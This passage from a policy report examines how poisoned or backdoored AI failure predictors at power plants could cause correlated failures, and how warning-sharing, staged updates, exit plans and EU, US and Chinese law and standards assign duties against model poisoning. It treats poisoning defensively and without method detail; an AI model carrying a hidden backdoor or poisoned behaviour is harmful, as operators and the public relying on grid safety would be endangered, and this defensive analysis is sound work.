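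Faster patching can itself cause outages. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, linked the outages of November 2026 to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. This plausibly explains some of the outages, though the flight disruption that week began with a faulty router.

### Sharing warnings between plants

Disclosure works when somebody has already identified a flaw, but a single plant may never have enough evidence to identify one in a failure predictor. Suppose each plant's generator fails once in five years and the predictor misses one failure in ten. Each plant then has a missed failure about once in 50 years and attributes it to bad luck. Across forty plants, the predictor misses a failure about every 15 months, and after a few years somebody who sees all the missed failures might notice that they involved the same type of bearing.

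Many industries already have a threat-sharing body that could do this work, such as North America's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members report suspicious activity, analysts look for patterns and remove details that identify the victim, and the centre warns the other members. For AI components, members should also report missed failures, sudden changes after an update and unexplained disagreements between a model and other instruments. They should do so even if nobody suspects an attack, because a body that waits for evidence of an attacker will learn about a poisoned model very late.

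Firms may stay silent because a report could embarrass them, reveal when a generator was out of service, or help a lawsuit against them. Plants that compete in the same electricity market may also worry about sharing operating data with one another. A sharing agreement can reduce these worries by limiting who sees a report and what they may use it for. The vendor should take part because only it can fix the model, but it should not be able to decide which reports the other plants see.

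### Staged updates

After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike added more testing and began releasing its updates in stages, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike*. In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a few customers, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. This would have limited the damage in 2024 because the faulty update crashed computers immediately.

Staged rollout works less well when a fault stays hidden. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months, until an unusual combination of conditions exposed it. A model that can no longer detect bearing wear could also run for a long time without visible problems. If the vendor tries a new version at two plants first, and each generator fails once in five years, it will wait two and a half years on average for a real failure. The vendor should replay recorded failures through the new model before the first stage, and use the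 stages to look for crashes, missing data and odd forecasts.

Releasing an update in stages also keeps a fault from reaching every plant at once, even if nobody has spotted it, because some plants still run the old version during the release. An industry could preserve this protection by agreeing that no new model will run at more than, say, half the plants until it has been in service for six months. The other plants would wait longer for improvements. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, and plants should be able to install them without also accepting a new model.

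### Fallback and exit plans

A fallback that works for one plant may fail when forty need it at once. The vibration alarms are a good fallback because each plant has its own. The plants share the vendor's support team, however, so if it has five engineers who can each restore two plants a week, the last of the forty plants waits four weeks. Even well-funded firms faced this problem when they had to make manual repairs after the CrowdStrike outage. Owners should ask how many customers the vendor could help in the same week and practise restoring the previous model themselves.

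An exit plan covers the longer loss of a vendor, such as when it goes bankrupt or the plants no longer trust it. A power company could keep its own sensor records in an open format and agree terms with a second supplier in advance. It should also check the second supplier's inventory, because a rival product built on the same poisoned base model would carry the same risk. If all forty plants name the same second supplier, it may not have the staff to serve them all, so one industry plan is more useful than forty identical private ones.

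### Paying for the code that everyone uses

VentureBeat notes that small teams, many of them staffed by volunteers, maintain many of the open-source projects behind critical infrastructure. A flaw in one of these projects puts every product that uses it at risk. Volunteers who receive a surge of flaw reports cannot assign paid staff to them, as large companies can. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

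Joint funding is the natural answer to the problem of the forty plants, since a contribution to a shared library protects every contributor. One channel is Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has partnered with the project to help maintainers handle bug reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans that the company also offers maintainers, but VulnCheck points out that the service leaves maintainers to check the results. At present, paying people to review and repair code would probably do more good than paying to find more flaws.

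A better option is to rule out whole classes of flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a set size, not just those a test tries. For instance, it can show that none of these inputs makes a test program built from the library crash with a memory error. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that had gone undetected for years.

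Formal verification is especially economical for shared components, because one proof protects every product that uses the verified version of a library. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that no human team could have written at a reasonable price. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

A proof covers only what its writers chose to state. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. The software a verified program runs on can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how deliberately testing a compression program verified with the proof language Lean on unusual inputs revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not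 cover.

For the generator, proofs could make the libraries that read files and encrypt traffic much safer. The proofs could not show that the model recognises a failing bearing, because nobody can write down exactly which vibration readings mean that a bearing is failing. They would also have to cover each new version, and they would not stop an attacker from publishing a malicious release under a verified library's name.

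### Do common standards make everyone equally vulnerable?

Critics of uniformity can point out that common standards push firms towards the same products. If a contract accepts only certified models, and only two vendors can afford certification, the industry may go from ten models to two. In the earlier calculation, that would raise average harm from 24 to 102, unless the certified models were safer.

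A shared standard can also lead many firms to make similar mistakes. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Many still had no fix. The flaws were in the products, not the protocol, so different firms had to fix them separately.

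Defenders of shared parts reply that ten neglected components can be worse than one that experts have examined closely. The break-even figure is how much safer the shared component must be to match the separate ones. If harm grows with the square of the number of victims, a single component must be 34 times safer to match 100 separate ones, about eight times safer to match ten suppliers of equal size, and about twice as safe to match two.

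A 34-fold improvement is possible for ordinary software. A proof can rule out a whole class of memory errors in a shared library, and few firms could afford to do the same for their own. Nobody can show such an improvement for a trained model, because there is no reliable way to find a backdoor or to list the faults that the model will miss.

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, offers only limited guidance here. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone. They mainly study hiring, where firms compete for the same applicants. Power stations do not compete for the same bearings, so the result applies poorly to them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*,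 conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, but they consider fairness to individuals in areas such as hiring and lending. Neither paper shows what would happen to a grid if forty generators lost their warnings at the same time.

Firms can also follow the same standard without using the same components. Many products encrypt their traffic with the TLS protocol, for example, but use different libraries to implement it. The certificate flaw in wolfSSL was a mistake in that library, so products that used OpenSSL did not have it. Firms in an industry could likewise agree on how to test failure predictors, record their origins and deliver updates, but buy the models from different suppliers.

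Using different models need not reduce accuracy much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that, for many tasks, several models are equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying from different companies is not enough. Plants would get more independence by using models with different methods or sensors, and the most by using a simple alarm that involves no learning.

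The sensible approach is for firms to share the parts that experts can test thoroughly, such as encryption libraries and update tools, and to vary the parts that experts cannot, such as the models themselves. Somebody first has to know how concentrated the industry already is. A trusted industry body could collect its members' inventories and calculate the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, for each base model and major library. It would have to keep the result secure, since attackers could use a list of the components that most plants depend on to decide where to start.

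## What does the law require?

Power companies do not have to report their inventories to an industry body, and vendors do not have to supply inventories, unless a contract or law requires it.

In the European Union, four laws matter most for the generator. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. NIS2, a directive that each member state has to turn into national law, covers the cybersecurity of operators in critical sectors. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines.

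| From | Law | Who has the duty | What begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | NIS2 | Operators in critical sectors | Managing supplier risk and reporting incidents |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Machine manufacturers | Protecting safety-critical software and data from corruption |
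| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk AI for critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity, documentation and supplier agreements |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Secure design, checks on components and support periods |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Providers of AI safety components in regulated products, including machines | AI requirements for those products |

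The two AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties would otherwise have started in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products. Legislators postponed them largely because the supporting standards were late.

If a vendor sells the first unit of a high-risk design before the deadline, it can keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. Because plants rarely replace equipment, some could still be running exempt AI in the 2040s. The rule also gives vendors a reason to put off improvements, and it does not settle whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

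### Is the generator's model high-risk?

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty applies only to high-risk systems. An industrial system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, as the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains. It can also be high-risk under the rules for regulated products such as lifts. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must then be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside assessment.

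Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that go with its draft guidelines on classification.

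| AI system | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | Not high-risk | It has no direct link to harm |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk | It supports critical functions |
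| Measures pressure in a water system | High-risk | It meets the definition of a safety component |

The generator's failure predictor closely resembles the pipeline tool. It gives advice, and a separate trip stops the generator if vibration gets too high. The predictor is therefore probably not high-risk, and the AI Act's rules on poisoned models would not apply to it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis by an Irish law firm, calls the route to high-risk status for infrastructure "a narrow gateway".

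The outage warning differs little from the anomaly detector, since both monitor data and inform operators. The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a vendor might stay outside the high-risk rules by describing its product as a maintenance aid, unless the product's failure would endanger people.

The examples also assess each system separately. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, yet it does not classify the forecasting system as high-risk. By the same reasoning, a failure predictor would not be high-risk even if forty power stations relied on it.

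### Article 15 on cybersecurity

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the law's text, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data and model poisoning, among other attacks. The draft standard prEN 18282 uses these five verbs as its headings.

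Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figure. Providers must also state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions. This would help a power company compare two products if the vendors chose a useful measure, such as the share of real failures caught.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a scholarly analysis, points out that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. Article 15 covers the two cases in separate paragraphs. One requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the other deals with attacks. A plant that mislabels its maintenance records by accident can do the same damage as one that does so deliberately, and the vendor may never learn which happened. A sensible vendor would therefore check the records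 the same way in both cases.

### How a firm becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, the provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A firm that uses the system in its work is a deployer. The vendor starts as the provider and the power company as the deployer, but the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways another firm can become the provider of a high-risk system.

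| What the firm does | How it could happen with the generator |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | The integrator sells the product under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk | The power company rebuilds a model that the vendor sold as a safety component |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The power company relies on the failure forecasts to decide whether the generator is safe to restart |

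The change of purpose is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't require modifying the software. Retraining makes the power company a Developer under the ETSI standard, but under the AI Act, retraining a system that is not high-risk makes the company a provider of high-risk AI only if the system's purpose also changes.

When another firm becomes the provider, the original provider must give that firm technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the vendor's manual could therefore leave the power company with all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them. The company should read that manual before it uses the forecasts for a new purpose.

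*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the duty to cooperate can apply to firms that do not sell high-risk AI themselves. CERRE wants clearer limits on when it does. Vendors have a strong reason to want clearer limits too, because the Omnibus made breaches of the duty punishable. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

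Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The requirement does not cover suppliers that release tools or components to the public under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model.

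### What changed for machines

Before the Omnibus, an AI safety component in a machine could fall under both the full AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where very few of the Act's articles apply. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, describes this in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* as a way to exclude the Act's technical obligations.

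The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on cybersecurity, data quality, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They do not have to reflect Article 25, so unless the Commission goes further, a machine builder will have no statutory right to a written agreement with the firm that supplies its model. An AI system that also counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure seems to stay under the AI Act, because the exemption covers only the product route.

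Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation already requires "protection against corruption". Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to that software. If a turbine maker builds a safety-critical model into the controls of a new machine, it has to protect the model's weights, and the machine should record when somebody replaces them. These safeguards would not help if the weights were already poisoned when the maker installed them.

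The rules apply to machines that manufacturers put on the market from 20 January 2027, so they would not normally cover the power company's existing generator. They could cover it if someone substantially modified it in a way that affected its safety.

### Presumption of conformity

Laws such as the AI Act set broad requirements and leave the technical details to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority can still challenge the product if there is evidence of a problem. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that it meets the law.

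A finished standard does not create the presumption immediately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the process has three steps after the drafting:

1. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
2. The Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the AI Act.
3. If it does, the Commission arranges for a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

This distinction already matters for EN 18286, the quality management standard. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. A provider should check that the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal before relying on the standard, because neither adopting nor publishing the standard is enough.

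The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists that standard as the only one published for the AI Act's high-risk rules, with the others still in development. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and also their second, which the Parliament gives as August 2025 and a timeline from the Council of the EU gives as August 2026. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 as planned, the Commission will have less than 11 months to review it before the infrastructure rules apply.

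### When the law applies before its standards

The law applies even when a standard is missing. If prEN 18282 were late again, a provider of high-risk AI for the grid would still have to comply with Article 15 from December 2027. It would have to choose its own measures against poisoning and justify them in its documentation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers in this position to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to consider the state of science and technology as well. For poisoned sensor data, that would mean following research that changes from month to month.

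A late standard can also force a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer can do this for a product with high-risk AI only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A single requirement that neither covers, such as cybersecurity, would rule out self-assessment. By contrast, the AI Act lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own systems even without standards.

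The Omnibus links the AI Act to two other laws. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, machine makers can use the standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The vendor still cannot ignore poisoned models, because its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must show that the product achieves the protection Article 15 requires.

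Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also coming late. The Commission's request to the standards bodies set deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. CENELEC expects to publish its amendments to IEC 62443 in August 2027, which would leave vendors four months to adapt their development processes.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of vendors

The Cyber Resilience Act matters more to the generator than the AI Act does, because it applies whether or not a product is classed as high-risk. The vendor's monitoring software is within scope because it connects to the plant's network. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance in July 2026, with 67 practical examples, covering open-source software, remote data processing, substantial modifications and support periods.

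Under Article 13, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds third-party components into a product, including free open-source ones. The recitals, which explain the law, suggest checking a component's update history, searching a database of known vulnerabilities or running extra security tests. These are good checks for a library, but they would probably miss an unreported backdoor in a downloaded model. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must also tell the component's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product.

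The Act requires a machine-readable software bill of materials, but the bill only has to cover top-level dependencies. That is far less than the G7's 50 elements for AI. A vendor could list the libraries its product calls directly and leave out the base model it derived its weights from. The vendor also doesn't have to show the list to customers, although authorities can request it. The power company therefore still needs a contract to get the inventory it would search after a warning.

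Vendors must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long customers can reasonably expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the vendor expects customers to use the product for less time. Five years should therefore not be enough for monitoring equipment that plants normally keep for 15 years. The duty covers security flaws, so a vendor could meet it and still stop retraining the model as the generator aged.

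The reporting duty has applied since September 2026 and also covers products already on the market. When a vendor learns that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must also inform affected users. The same two deadlines apply to a severe incident, such as a break-in that lets an attacker put malware into the vendor's updates. A vendor does not have to report a model that has merely started to miss worn bearings, because nobody has exploited a flaw. Those missed failures could be evidence that the model was poisoned, but they fall outside the duty until somebody suspects an attack.

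Most of the other duties apply only to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027, or that the manufacturer substantially modifies after that date.

### What NIS2 asks of operators

NIS2 puts duties on power companies themselves. Article 21 requires them to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. They must consider each supplier's specific vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. Managers must approve the measures and can be held liable if their company breaches Article 21. For large power companies, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

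The word "direct" limits this duty. The equipment vendor is a direct supplier, but the firm that posted the pre-trained model is not. A power company could examine its vendor thoroughly without asking where the model came from. It would be wiser to ask, because the vendor's choice of model is part of the quality of its product.

Article 22 of NIS2 also addresses shared risk. It allows national authorities to work with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess a critical supply chain for the whole Union, and operators must take the results into account. An assessment of failure predictors could show that forty power stations depend on one base model. However, the authorities choose which supply chains to assess, and NIS2 does not require operators to report which models they use.

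### Who answers for a poisoned base model?

Suppose somebody poisoned timeseries-base, the model Example Lab posted for free under an open-source licence, and the vendor built its failure predictor on it. For the table, also suppose that all the laws above already apply and that the lab earns nothing from the model.

| Firm | If the predictor is not high-risk | If the vendor sells it as a safety component of the grid |
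|---|---|---|
| Example Lab | No duty under the AI Act, and probably none under the Cyber Resilience Act | Still exempt from the written agreement |
| Vendor | Due diligence on the model, and fixing the flaw once it knows | Also responsible for measures against model poisoning |
| Integrator | Few duties unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the product | Becomes the provider if it sells the system under its own name |
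| Power company | Supplier checks under NIS2 | Also has to follow the instructions, oversee the system and report problems |

In both cases, the vendor is the main firm that answers to the authorities. The open-source exemptions cover the lab, but not a company that builds a commercial product on the lab's work. This division is reasonable, since the vendor earns money from the product and can choose another model. But the vendor may have no way to find the poison, and the lab, which knows how it trained the model, has no duty to explain. A vendor that checked carefully and found nothing may also have complied with the Cyber Resilience Act, in which case only the attacker broke it.

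An organisation that supports open-source projects used in commercial products can count as a "steward" under the Cyber Resilience Act. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they cannot fine it. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a file containing only model weights counts. This matters less once a vendor puts the weights into its product, because the Act's duties apply to the product as a whole.

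The exemption from the written agreement does not apply if the base model is a general-purpose one, such as an openly available language model. A vendor of high-risk AI would then need an agreement with the model's developer. However, a vendor that downloads the model may never have contacted the developer, and the Act does not specify whether a public licence would be enough.

The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the AI Act does not address who must comply when somebody modifies a general-purpose model. Under the threshold Orrick uses, a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. A vendor that fine-tunes a large language model on maintenance records would normally use far less, so the original developer would remain the model's provider and the vendor would be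 responsible for the finished system.

These laws deal with duties to authorities and do not guarantee that the power company gets its money back. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries and damage to private property. A broken generator is business property, so the company would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national law.

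### Binding and voluntary rules in the United States

American rules for the power grid are binding, but they cover only certain equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can penalise utilities that break them. NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013-2, requires a utility to have a plan for managing cybersecurity risk when it buys systems that matter to the grid. The plan must include processes for six subjects:

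- notice of security incidents at the vendor
- joint responses to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks on the integrity and origin of software and patches
- control of the vendor's remote access

Auditors check whether the utility has the plan and follows it. The standard does not cover the terms of the final contract or the vendor's performance, so a utility can comply even if its vendor refuses a request. None of the six subjects concerns training data or model performance.

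CIP-013-2 may not cover the generator's failure predictor. NERC's security standards focus on equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, so a model that predicts failures 30 days ahead would rarely qualify. Power stations below 1,500 megawatts are also mostly exempt from CIP-013-2. Other NERC security standards can apply to the monitoring server if it shares a protected network with critical equipment. In September 2025, FERC ordered NERC to extend the supply-chain rules to such devices and to strengthen how utilities identify, assess and respond to supplier risks. NERC has 18 months to propose the changes, with a deadline in 2027.

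A smaller change, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April 2026. It requires utilities to be able to identify and disable vendors' remote access at lower-impact sites, and to detect malicious traffic over those connections. This would help a smaller power station whose vendor retrains the station's AI model from a cloud service.

The documents that deal with AI in detail, such as NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile and the joint guidance on AI in operational technology, are voluntary. The binding American rules cover suppliers but do not mention AI. Water utilities have no national equivalent of CIP-013.

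### China's rules

China combines binding laws with national standards that are mostly voluntary in form. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a general commitment to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision. The *Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021) more specifically require operators that the authorities designate as critical to give priority to "secure and trustworthy" products and sign security agreements with their suppliers. Purchases that could affect national security must undergo a government review. Under separate rules from 2021, a vendor that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for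 the public, so they would not cover the generator's failure predictor. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets security requirements for the services that the measures do cover, including for their training data. GB/T 22239-2019 has extra requirements for industrial control systems. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, but GB/T 22239 provides the baseline for the graded protection scheme, which the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to follow.

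## How do standards bodies, regulators and consortia compare?

The laws and voluntary texts relevant to the generator's failure predictor come from standards bodies such as ISO and ETSI, governments and regulators, and consortia such as CoSAI.

| | Standards bodies | Governments and regulators | Consortia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts whom national bodies or member firms send | Officials and legislators, usually after consultation | Staff of member firms, and volunteers |
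| Who can read it | Anyone for ETSI; mostly buyers for ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC | Anyone | Usually anyone |
| How long it takes | From eight months, for a text that already existed, to four years or more | 11 months for the G7's inventory elements; over three years for the AI Act | About a year for OpenSSF's model-signing tool |
| Who must follow it | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Everyone within a law's scope; nobody for guidance | Nobody, unless a contract or the rules of membership require it |
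| What happens to those who do not | They may lose a certificate, a contract or an easy way to show that they obey the law | Fines or a sales ban under a law; nothing under guidance | They may lose certification, or customers who ask for it |

Some wording makes a standard look more binding than it is. On the cover of the draft prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC write that their members are "bound to comply" with certain rules if the draft becomes a European Standard. Those members are national standards bodies, which would have to adopt the text unchanged, but the standard would stay voluntary for the generator's vendor.

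### Speed against consensus

| Text | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2022, when work began | 14 October 2026 | About four years |
| prEN 18282 | 2 October 2024, when the project began | 12 January 2027, if the plan holds | 27 months |
| OpenSSF's model-signing tool | Around early 2024 | 4 April 2025, version 1.0 | About a year |
| G7 inventory elements | June 2025, with an outline | 12 May 2026 | 11 months |
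| ETSI EN 304 223 | April 2025, as a technical specification | December 2025, as a European Standard | Eight months |

These periods are not strictly comparable. ETSI's eight months cover only the promotion of a finished specification to a standard. That specification drew on a code of practice that the British government put out for comment in May 2024, and counting from then, the standard took 19 months. The G7's 11 months also leave out whatever work came before the outline.

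Drafting took most of the time needed to develop ISO/IEC 27090. The committee took about three years to produce a draft for public comment, which *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, dates to April 2025. Comments closed that July. The text reached the final-draft stage on 12 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), and ISO and IEC published it seven months later. Skipping the last vote would therefore save a committee only months.

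In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also tried to shorten drafting by asking their AI committee to form a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can settle wording quickly, but it is less likely to notice when a clause doesn't make sense for a power station, for example. CEN and CENELEC respond that the working groups still see each draft and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The two bodies wanted the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, but prEN 18282 will narrowly miss that date even if it stays on schedule.

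Critics of slow, consensus-based standard-setting have a good case in AI security. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* says an ISO standard takes three years or more to produce, while risks and controls change daily. When work on ISO/IEC 27090 began, ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist. The same source also acknowledges that ISO keeps improving its standards after publication, and that the best of them give a market a stable base.

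Documents published quickly also go out of date. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners advised outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, and experiments undermined that advice within months. How often an organisation revises a text may therefore matter more than how quickly it finishes the first edition. NCSC-NZ and its partners revised their supply-chain guidance in March 2026, and ANSSI expects the G7 elements to change as AI develops. ETSI promoted its text in December 2025 with a reading list whose dated entries are all from 2024 or earlier. The list includes a second draft of a framework that NIST had finished in 2023.

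Some subjects suit a slow process better than others. The vendor's duty to tell the power company about a changed model will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, so a committee can take three years to agree on it. But a list of the best ways to detect a poisoned vibration record belongs in guidance that somebody updates every few months.

### The price of reading a standard

ETSI publishes its standards for free, and EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, refers readers to ETSI's free copy. DIN (2026) sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 from €233.60, about three times the price of the 2025 draft.

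An equipment vendor can easily afford both, but the price matters more to a volunteer who maintains a software library, a researcher who wants to test whether a clause works, or a small utility deciding which standard to name in a contract. A buyer who has read only the free summary may demand conformity without knowing that the clause it cares about is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

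*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC use the income from charging readers for standards to bring experts together and check the quality of the texts. ETSI relies mainly on membership fees, and most of its members are companies. A body that charges members instead of readers depends more heavily on the firms that will have to follow its standards.

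People can sometimes see a draft without buying it. CEN (2025) reports that all its national members make draft national standards available to anyone who asks, and that 31 of them (91.2%) run online platforms for comments. On finished standards, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in March 2024 that the public interest can require access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission applies this ruling only to standards already cited in the Official Journal. The power company might therefore get prEN 18282 free once it is cited, but the vendor needs to read it earlier, while designing the product.

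The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the AI Act's standards. ETSI's AI security standard was finished first and is free to read, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act, and EVS lists no directive or regulation for it.

### Who sits on the European committee?

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for prEN 18282 and does not publish its membership. For its 2025 investigation *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public material and found 143 people who said they took part in the committee.

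| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European firms had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei each had four current employees on it.

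In January 2025, the European Commission told the group that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But a year later, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on the committee's March 2025 survey of its members. The Commission gave no exact shares, and the survey results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

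Both counts could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them as industry, which puts industry's share at 55%. If the same 24 people described themselves as independent in a survey, the non-industry share of the campaign group's sample would be 62%. The group's method also misses members who do not advertise their work online, and consultants have more reason to advertise than civil servants do. The question can't be settled unless consultants name their clients, which nobody requires them to do.

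Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National delegations vote on European standards, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "have the same line manager". Companies can also shape a text early, because working groups often start from an empty page. A firm that offers its internal policy as a first draft can influence how everyone else approaches the standard, and will later find the standard easy to follow.

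The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who build the systems. It rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every firm that sells AI. This is a strong argument for including suppliers but a weaker one for keeping their names secret, since an expert's knowledge is just as useful when their employer is known.

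Other interests are also represented. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions and consumer groups lead the work on inclusiveness. The EU pays four such organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards in all subjects, not only AI.

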